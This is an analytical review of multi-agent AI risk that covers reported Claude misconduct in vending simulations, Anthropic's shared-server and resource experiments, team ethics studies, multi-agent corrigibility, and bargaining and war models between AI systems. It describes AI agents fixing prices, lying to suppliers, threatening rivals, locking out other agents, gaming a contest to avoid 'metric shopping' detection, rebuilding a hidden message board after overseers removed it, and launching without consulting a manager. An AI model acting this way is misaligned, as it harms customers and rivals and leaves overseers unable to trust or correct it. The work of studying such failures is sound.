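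In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview went further by making a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatening to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that Claude models of this period lied about paying refunds.

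Anthropic linked some of this conduct to training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The company found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs then found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model was also much worse at business. In the solo version of the test, its final balance at the highest effort setting was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Lost training may not explain the whole drop, since Opus 4.8 earned $5,787 at a lower effort setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning at the highest setting filled the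 model's memory and made it forget more.

Some of the misconduct remained after Anthropic removed the training, although Anderson writes that it disappeared. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When it declined to act unethically, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. An agent that behaves well only to avoid penalties may behave badly when it doesn't expect one.

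The deception returned within two weeks, in Anthropic's next release, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, much as Mythos Preview had done.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 called it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of its behaviour. Yet in the Arena, Opus 5 invented competing quotes and broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Anthropic had acknowledged in the spring that it did little testing of long contests between agents, so a good audit score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in such contests.

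Anthropic may have left the business training out of these later models, in which case something else can produce the same conduct, or it may have used a revised version that did not solve the problem. Other parts of training may also have differed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment.

Mowshowitz objects in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* that removing the training has its own drawback, because models need to learn how to deal with adversaries. An honest agent that wires money to fraudsters is not much use to its principal. But models may be able to compete well without being dishonest. GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while paying refunds and quoting real prices to suppliers, although it joined price cartels. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without encouraging misconduct.

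The Arena measures how models behave when someone tells them to win and threatens them with closure, not what they would learn if a developer trained them in it. Rivalry cannot fully explain the misconduct, since Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 also behaved in somewhat concerning ways in the solo version. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, so it might have treated real customers better.

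### The natural selection argument

Anthropic did not want a dishonest model and changed its training when it found the problem. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition may defeat such efforts in the long run. He reasoned that if AI systems vary, later systems inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits help a system spread, then natural selection will make those traits more common. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that deceive people and gain power.

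The three conditions imply only that the population of AI systems will change. Hendrycks's conclusion that it will change for the worse also depends on harmful traits spreading better than harmless ones.

Variation is the easiest condition to accept, though AI systems vary less than animals do. Models from a few developers do much of the work that AI does, and every copy of a model starts out the same. For example, copies of Claude Opus 5 played Pham and colleagues' race game much more uniformly than people did. Selection has little effect among identical copies. But different instructions and further training make copies behave differently, and developers release new models every few months.

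It is more doubtful that AI models inherit traits. They do not have offspring, but developers reuse methods that worked and often train new models on the outputs of older ones. Unlike evolution, developers can also remove a trait on purpose in a single generation, as Anthropic tried to do with Opus 4.8. Deception returned in Fable 5, which suggests that such removals may not last. Traits might also be passed on by accident. Anderson points out that accounts of agents' misconduct will end up in later models' training data and could encourage more misconduct, but does not expect a large effect from a single incident.

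Most of the disagreement is about differential success, or how much better some kinds of agents do than others. Suppose each deceptive agent wins 10 percent more customers than each honest one in every generation, and companies copy agents in proportion to the customers they win. If 1 percent of agents are deceptive at first, the ratio of deceptive to honest agents is 1 to 99 and grows by 10 percent per generation, so deceptive agents become the majority after 49 generations.

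Now suppose that a fraction *d* of the deceptive agents' customers find out and leave. The growth factor becomes 1.1 × (1 − *d*), which is less than 1 if *d* is more than about 9 percent. Deceptive agents then die out, even though they are better at winning customers. So whether selection favours deception depends on how often the people who choose between agents discover it.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object more broadly in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development resembles the domestication of animals, in which people choose what to breed and can favour docility over aggression. Developers sometimes make similar choices. Anthropic gave up much of its model's business performance for honesty, and OpenAI refused to let El and Zou fine-tune one of its models on election material, though it allowed the same training for sales and social media. Customers also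 have good reason to avoid an agent that might cheat them.

But developers and customers mostly select for agents that they themselves can trust. A shop may want a sales agent that reports honestly to its manager and exaggerates to buyers, and a cartel's victims don't choose the agents that overcharge them. Market choice protects outsiders only if someone can detect the harm and make whoever the agent works for pay for it, as liability does with drug companies. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where the harm is hard to see or falls on people who have no say in which agents are used.

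Efforts to catch misconduct can also favour agents that hide it. Anderson argues that if overseers break up the groups of agents they notice cooperating without permission, the remaining groups will be those that are hardest to notice or quickest to form again. During their attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board. OpenAI removed it without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Anderson also expects surviving groups to have more ambitious goals, but this incident offers little support for that, because the agents sought only the answers to their tests.

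Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks's warning would apply if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human supervision. Neither developers nor customers would then choose which systems survive, and being useful or trustworthy to people would no longer help a system spread.

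## How well-behaved AI agents can produce harmful group outcomes

The agents in the last section had instructions to win or training that rewarded winning. Groups of agents can also cause harm when nobody wants them to beat anyone. Their instructions may be incompatible, they may exhaust a resource they all need, or they may divide a job into such small parts that none of them considers how the whole job affects other people. These causes need different remedies. Clearer instructions won't stop agents from overusing a resource, and limiting each agent's usage won't help a team whose members all assume someone else is checking for harm.

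### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one server. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Nobody told them to compete, but only one version could replace the original. Anthropic observed 120 four-hour episodes per model.

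All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to lock each other out, shut down each other's programs and disguise their own. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent shut the others out for good. In others, all but one gave up, or all three accepted a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the experiment, most episodes ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

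The truce rate makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because models in the Mythos class often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at tasks and its willingness to cooperate are separate, and that a more capable model can use force sooner. Even a temporary lockout could do real damage on a server that customers relied on.

A truce is also not always what the agents' principals want. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest between their versions of the program and keep the one that performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then abandoned their own instructions, which ended the conflict but settled a question the agents had no authority to decide.

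It is debatable whether agents that sabotage strangers count as well behaved. A sensible engineer who found somebody else rewriting the same program would ask why before locking anyone out. The experiment shows poor judgement in individual models as well as a problem with groups. But a test of one agent alone on a server would have missed this flaw, because the agent would have had nobody to suspect. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the situation is not purely artificial.

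Training agents to give way more readily could make them too deferential. Anderson points out that agents need to avoid pointless fights without dropping their own task for one that a group of agents has chosen. An agent that never starts such fights may also be easier to recruit into collusion.

### Shared resources

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

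Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system picks one at random. Each agent has a 10 percent chance of being picked. An agent that sends two requests raises its chance to 2 in 11, or about 18 percent. If every agent does the same, each is back at 10 percent and the system has twice as much traffic. An agent can always raise its own chance by sending more requests, so traffic grows until the system fails or someone sets a limit.

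Groups of identical agents are especially prone to sudden failures of this kind. When Anthropic had copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies can also make the same trivial choices. In a project to build a computer game, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies tend to rush for the same slot, while a more varied group might include a few agents that wait their turn. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this because they will have different histories and often different underlying models.

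Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied a resource that can recover if its users hold back. Four AI agents, all copies of the same model, each ran a household that generated electricity by day and needed it at night. After using its own supply, each household was 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short every night, which made 11 kWh for the group. They could draw this from a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh and started half full. The agents' instructions were to keep their own electricity service going for as long as the simulation lasted. The instructions included a statement that heavy use could reduce the group's future supply, but no request for restraint. The agents could not communicate or see how much each of the others took.

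The reserve renewed itself like a fish population. If it held *S* kWh, it gained *rS*(1 − *S*/60) kWh each day, where *r* is the renewal rate. The gain peaks at 15*r* when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. Only *r* varied, which put this peak above or below the group's demand. The table shows how far below half full the reserve fell, on average, over 24 rounds.

| Demand as a share of peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
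|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

When the reserve could meet demand, the agents left it in good condition. When demand was 120 percent of what the reserve could meet, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. An empty reserve cannot renew itself, so the households then had to rely on costly grid electricity.

Very little restraint would have prevented this. At 120 percent, peak renewal is 9.17 kWh. If the households drew 11 kWh every night, and we ignore wear and storage losses, the reserve would be empty in the tenth round. If each household took half a kilowatt-hour less, or 5 percent of the 10 kWh it needed at night, the total would be 9 kWh, which the reserve could supply indefinitely.

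Selfishness alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households would have preserved the reserve in all four conditions if they valued electricity in the next round at 95 percent of electricity now. At 90 percent, they would have drained it about as badly as the models did. The models therefore behaved like selfish households that were also impatient, although the researchers note that poor planning or a failure to understand how the reserve renewed would look the same. Letting the models reason for longer cut Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 percent but did not help the other two models. Better planning by each household might therefore solve this particular problem, even without an agreement among households.

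If agents really do gain by taking more, better planning is not enough to stop them, and asking them to be fair may not be either. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for cheap computing time, and some repeatedly captured it while others went without. Across the paper's competition experiments, warnings and appeals to fairness often failed when the rules still rewarded the behaviour. A cap on requests to the job queue would be more reliable, because it would work regardless of the agents' goals.

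### Responsibility divided within a team

Agents that share a client and a goal can still do harm through how they divide the work. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, an AI consultancy advised a client on a problem that real companies had handled in ways US regulators alleged were unlawful. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had allegedly pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects. One was a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting misinformation. The other was a system for deciding, on a tight budget, which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

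Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goal better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. For the consultancy, another AI model judged ethics by how well proposals followed the principles that Anthropic trains its models on. Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher than the teams' on a scale from 1 to 7. Some single agents had refused the job, which counted as perfectly ethical, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know where the proposals came from also found the teams' less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents'.

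Ethical concerns seem to have got lost when managers divided up the work. Agents with a broad role raised concerns, while those that only searched the web or projected revenue did their part without considering them. Objecting had little effect, because the other agents ignored the objector's emails and then stopped writing to it. In one software run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues found that simply adding review did not close the gap. A reviewer can even make matters worse if the other agents stop checking their own work because they expect the reviewer to do it.

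A newer model closed most of the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents on some tasks. The table shows how much lower the teams scored, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On news recommendation, single agents and teams both became more careful with Opus 4.5, but by the same amount, so teams stayed just as far behind single agents. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, but this is weak evidence that teams are safe, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the team's procedures. The results show that testing a model alone can miss how a team of its copies will behave, though they do not show that teams are always less ethical than single agents.

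### Following the group and bypassing the overseer

Agents also influence each other's judgement. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions and let them update one at a time after seeing what everyone else thought. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, an agent's probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

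½[1 + tanh(*c*(*m* + *b*))]

Here *m* is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, *c* is the strength of conformity, and *b* is the model's own leaning toward the first opinion. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

Suppose *c* is 2 and *b*, the leaning toward the first opinion, is 0.1. An agent that sees an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 60 percent of the time. But if almost the whole group starts with the second opinion, the group gets stuck with about 97 percent holding it. If *b* is 0.5, the group returns to the first opinion. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents on about 30 percent. Outsiders can exploit this by joining a group, changing its majority opinion and leaving, although in one example it took 35 stubborn agents to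 change the majority in a group of 50.

The size of the group can matter too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents try to match each other's choice of word. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Both papers call such results collective misalignment, meaning that a group departs from its members' own leanings. Flint and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from conflict with human values.

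Groups can also ignore information that would have led them to a better decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts among them so that the ones they all had favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

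Corrigibility, an even more basic safety property, can also fail in groups. An agent is corrigible if it lets people check, correct or stop it. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are corrigible individually may not be corrigible in a group. In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign, wait for the marketing manager to decide, or cancel it. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 40 percent of what the first would have earned alone plus 60 percent of what the second would have.

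Both agents and the manager want the firm to make as much money as possible. But each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other agent's campaign to lose 0.48, and is unsure about both figures. The manager knows the true figures but sometimes makes the wrong choice. The table shows the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
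|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48) if the other campaign is cancelled, so each is corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 launches or waits, agent 1 does better by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, so both launch without consulting the manager. Each launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. By their own estimates, both agents would have been better off if both had waited.

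This cannot happen if the profits of the two campaigns add up. Agent 2's campaign then changes agent 1's expected profit by the same amount whether agent 1 launches, waits or cancels, so it doesn't affect which option is best for agent 1. An agent that would wait on its own therefore also waits when the other agent is present. The margins in the example are small, and the agents cannot talk or learn from each other, which might have helped them agree to wait. But Agrawal and colleagues find similar failures with many other ways of combining the profits, so the failures do not depend on the 40–60 split.

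### Whether aligning each system is enough

Before today's agents existed, researchers were already arguing about how much individual alignment can achieve. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) presents a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI software that can manage their staff, and companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. People enjoy plentiful cheap goods and find it hard to show in court that anyone has harmed them. By the time they realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

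Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Both versions end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI might therefore change little, because competitors would continue the process. Critch wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure and helping companies cooperate, as well as on aligning individual systems.

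Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the AI systems in the story seem misaligned in the ordinary sense. A company whose AI was faithful to its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast, but the shareholders would still receive the proceeds. If such an AI saw a catastrophe coming, it would explain the danger to the board and help find a way out, since the catastrophe would be as bad for the board as for everyone else.

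Christiano also doubts that companies that look after people would lose much ground to those that don't. He imagines an owner who saves 95 percent of their income while the average is 99 percent. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, this owner would lose about a third of their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold (Christiano's own rough estimate is half). Shulman made a related argument that faithful AI advisers would warn the leaders of the most powerful states that they were about to die along with everyone else, and that these states are few enough to negotiate and strong enough to impose a slowdown.

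Critch answered that a board might hear the warning and go ahead anyway. In his account, regular board meetings keep a company's AI manager close to what the board wants, but they also slow the company down. The AI warns that fewer meetings will make its decisions less faithful to the board's wishes, and the board accepts this because its rivals are also cutting meetings. Every board wishes the others would stop, but nobody arranges a deal. For Christiano, an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. So part of the dispute is about what counts as misalignment, but Critch and Christiano also disagree about whether well-informed principals would manage to make a deal.

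The threshold game helps show when a warning would be enough. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable only when the risk is above 10 percent. If both sides believed the risk was 5 percent, an adviser that convinced them it was 20 percent would make a stable agreement possible. But if the true risk were 5 percent, honest advice would leave them in a prisoner's dilemma. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest when extinction is close and nearly certain, and weaker when each company's next step adds only a little danger. AI developers' behaviour in 2026 gives Critch some support, because their leaders described the danger publicly but still had no binding limit on speed by December.

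The experiments confirm Critch's view that agents that behave well alone may behave badly in a group, at least for some models and tasks. But Mythos 5's truces and the smaller ethics gap in teams of Opus 4.5 suggest that better individual models can prevent many group failures, as Christiano would expect. None of the experiments tested how several human principals would respond if their agents warned them of a shared danger. A more direct test would give each rival manager an AI adviser, vary how accurately the advisers forecast a disaster, and measure how often the managers made a deal and kept it.

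## Why capable AI agents might fight when a bargain exists

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether rivals who understand a shared danger would make a deal. Political scientists face a similar puzzle about war. War harms both sides, so two states that can foresee the likely result would both gain by settling on roughly that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why even rational leaders sometimes fail to settle. His answer applies to any contest that harms both sides, including a price war or an exchange of cyberattacks between AI agents.

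Suppose AI agents A and B dispute 100 units of computing power. If they fight, A takes everything with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Fighting also uses up resources worth 10 units to each of them, so it is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units leaves both at least as well off as fighting. This bargaining range is 20 units wide because each agent saves 10 units by not fighting.

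The result requires that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon doubts that the second condition often fails, because rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a bargain exists even if the prize is indivisible. In the example, a lottery that gave A a 60 percent chance of everything would spare both sides the losses from fighting, but the loser might fight anyway.

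### Hidden strength and hidden costs

Disagreement about who would win a fight can rule out a deal. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B thinks A would win with probability 0.5. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it wants at least that much. B expects 50 − 10 = 40, so it offers A at most 60, and no split satisfies both. With these losses, a deal is possible only if A's estimate of its chances is at most 20 percentage points higher than B's. If each side would lose only 2 by fighting, the limit would be 4 points. Smaller disagreements can therefore prevent a deal when agents can fight with little loss to themselves, such as through automated cyberattacks.

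Fearon argues that disagreement about who would win does not by itself explain a fight. Two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they could gain by telling each other what they know. But each side may also get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

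Rivals can also fight when they agree on who is stronger. Suppose both put A's chance of winning a prize worth 100 at 0.6, but A does not know whether a fight would cost B 10 or 30. B would let A have up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. If A can make only one demand, it can ask for 70, which B would accept in either case, or ask for 90 and fight if B's costs are low. A fight is worth 50 to A. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's costs are high, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. That is more than 70, so A accepts a 40 percent risk of fighting. B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would announce that in either case. A costly signal, such as mobilising troops, is more believable, but Fearon points out that it can itself make war more likely.

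The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects such misjudgements to be especially likely between AI systems and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Two AI systems could also misjudge each other, since they may start with different priors, the assumptions through which they interpret evidence. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, these differences could come from the random numbers used to start a model's training or from the opponents it trained against. Sharing every fact might then not be enough to prevent misjudgements, contrary to what Fearon assumes about rational rivals.

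### Shifting power

Fearon's other main explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it. An advantage from striking first can cause this. Suppose a surprise attack adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. A could then get 75 − 10 = 65 by striking first, and B could get 55 − 10 = 45. These add up to 110, so however they split the 100 units, at least one of them would gain by attacking. An equal split would still leave neither side worse off than a fight without surprise, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

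A shift in power has a similar effect. Suppose A and B divide 100 units this year and 100 next year. Whoever wins a fight takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. A has a 30 percent chance of winning this year but will have a 90 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to B and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to A, so a deal that gave B between 130 and 150 over the two years would leave both better off than fighting. But next year B would expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so A could demand everything. A can give B at most 100 this year, which is less than the 130 B expects from fighting now, so B attacks.

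In this example, B fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger. It has no private information and does not expect A to attack. If A's chance next year were 60 percent or less, B could count on at least 30 units then, and the two could keep the peace.

Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain surprise attacks, preventive wars, and fights over things that make their owner stronger, such as strategic territory. Computing power would probably be another example, since an AI system that gained some could use it to improve itself and then demand more.

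The risk of a fight depends on how fast the two agents improve relative to each other. Suppose each agent's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability, and A starts with 30 units of capability and B with 70. If both improve tenfold, their chances stay the same. A's chance exceeds 60 percent only if its capability grows by a factor more than 3.5 times B's. Two systems that improve quickly at similar rates may therefore be less dangerous to each other than a pair in which only one improves quickly.

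Goldstein expects AI capabilities to increase in sudden jumps and proposes capping them. Even the side that is gaining capabilities faster may want a cap. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. An AI system could accept a limit on its computing power for the same reason, if its rival could verify it.

The argument also applies to the states developing the systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman use the same logic to warn that a nuclear-armed rival might attack a project to build superintelligence.

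### One superintelligence or many

Differences in speed may also determine how many powerful AI systems survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the polarity problem. In their model, the first system to become powerful tries to disable its rival permanently, and the rival tries to build a defence. The leader succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose a defence takes 3 days to prepare. If an attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader wins easily. If an attack takes 30 days and the rival is only 15 days behind, the rival has a defence ready by day 18 and both survive. The time a system needs to develop before it can prepare an attack or defence makes no difference if it is the same for both systems. But if the rival took 20 days longer than the leader to develop, its defence would not be ready until day 38, after the leader's attack on day 30, and it would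 lose.

A leading system that could win might still not attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above one third. If retaliation reduced the value of a failed attack to 0, that chance would have to be above 60 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker. They also recommend keeping each system unsure whether it is ahead, because a system that may be behind has more reason to spend its time on defence.

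This seems to contradict Fearon, who argues that uncertainty about strength causes wars. The difference is that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the systems cannot bargain. Knowing each other's strength helps rivals find a deal if they can make and keep one, but otherwise it helps the leader judge when it is safe to attack. They base their assumption on Fearon's commitment problem, since the leader could accept a concession from the weaker system and attack anyway. They allow that gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word.

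Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single system probably won't share them, but a large population would probably include some that side with humanity. This holds only if the systems' chances are largely independent, which they may not be if developers use the same methods. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could be casualties if the systems fought persistently, so their preference for several systems depends on how well those systems can bargain.

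### Three reasonable ideas of a fair deal

Two agents, A and B, that know each other's strength and can enforce any contract still have to choose which contract to make. Let *u* be A's payoff and *v* be B's, with both at 0 if they fail to agree, and let the best available deals lie on the curve *v* = 1 − *u*². Along this curve, a higher payoff for A always means a lower one for B. Three well-known rules for choosing a deal give different points on the curve.

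The utilitarian rule maximises the total, *u* + 1 − *u*², whose slope of 1 − 2*u* is zero at *u* = 0.5. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, *u*(1 − *u*²), whose slope of 1 − 3*u*² is zero at *u* = 0.577. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. That maximum is 1 for both sides here, so *u* = *v* = 1 − *u*², which gives *u* = 0.618.

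| Rule | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.250 |
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 1.244 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.236 |

A reasonable agent could defend any of these rules. The utilitarian rule produces the largest total payoff, but it requires a common unit for comparing the two agents' payoffs. Doubling the weight on A's payoff would make the rule give everything to A. The other two rules don't depend on the units.

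Now suppose each agent demands what its own rule would give it. The next table shows whether the two demands fit on the curve.

| | B demands 0.750 (utilitarian) | B demands 0.667 (Nash) | B demands 0.618 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.500 (utilitarian) | Fit exactly | Fit, with some left over | Fit, with some left over |
| A demands 0.577 (Nash) | Incompatible | Fit exactly | Fit, with some left over |
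| A demands 0.618 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Incompatible | Incompatible | Fit exactly |

The demands are incompatible whenever A's rule gives A more than B's rule does. The totals under the three rules differ by only about 1 percent, yet if neither agent backs down, both get nothing.

An agent might refuse an offer it considers unfair, even if refusing leads to a fight, because a reputation for accepting anything would encourage others to exploit it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could pick up standards of fairness in training or by imitating people, whose own standards vary. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42–48 percent, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

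If the agents try to agree on a rule before dividing anything, they face another bargaining problem, because each rule favours one of them. Choosing a method for choosing the rule raises the same problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes these as "incompatibility problems all the way down". It grants that many agents might reason their way to a compromise both sides could accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

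### Commitment races

An agent can sometimes avoid compromising by committing first. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver can still turn. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could lead to a race. An agent that looks only at future consequences will give in to a threat it believes, and it will threaten any agent it expects to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. This can make it commit before it has thought carefully, though both would gain if they waited and learned more.

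Suppose two agents would normally split 100 units equally, but each can irrevocably program itself to demand 60. If only one does, the other settles for 40. If both do, they fight and end up with 10 each. An agent expects to gain by committing if it thinks there is less than a 25 percent chance that the other will commit at the same time. If each agent puts that chance at 20 percent, both will commit, and each will end up with 40 units less than an equal split would have given it.

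The risk depends on how quickly each agent can verify what the other has done. If B sees A's commitment immediately, B settles for 40. If verification takes a day, both may commit before either learns what the other has done, so a monitoring lag is dangerous here too.

Even commitments made in self-defence can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war. In the example above, this would happen if B demanded 0.667 and A demanded 0.618.

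One objection is that people seldom make such extreme commitments. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make one just by changing its own code, and that some AI systems might be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and his argument rests on thought experiments. Payne's simulated crises, in which credible threats led two copies of Claude to escalate, support the argument only slightly.

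### Proving strength without revealing the plan

If hidden information is preventing a bargain, a rival could reveal only what the other side needs to know. An agent might let a trusted evaluator test its attack software against a copy of its rival's defences and report only how often the attacks succeeded. Two rivals who had put A's chance of winning at 0.8 and 0.5 might then both accept 0.6, which would reopen a bargaining range between 50 and 70.

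But sharing even a single number can help a rival. If the rival learns that its own defences fail half the time, it will start looking for the weakness, and fixing it would reduce the advantage that the test measured. Fearon describes the same trade-off for states, which can reveal their strength to get a better deal or hide it to keep the benefit of surprise.

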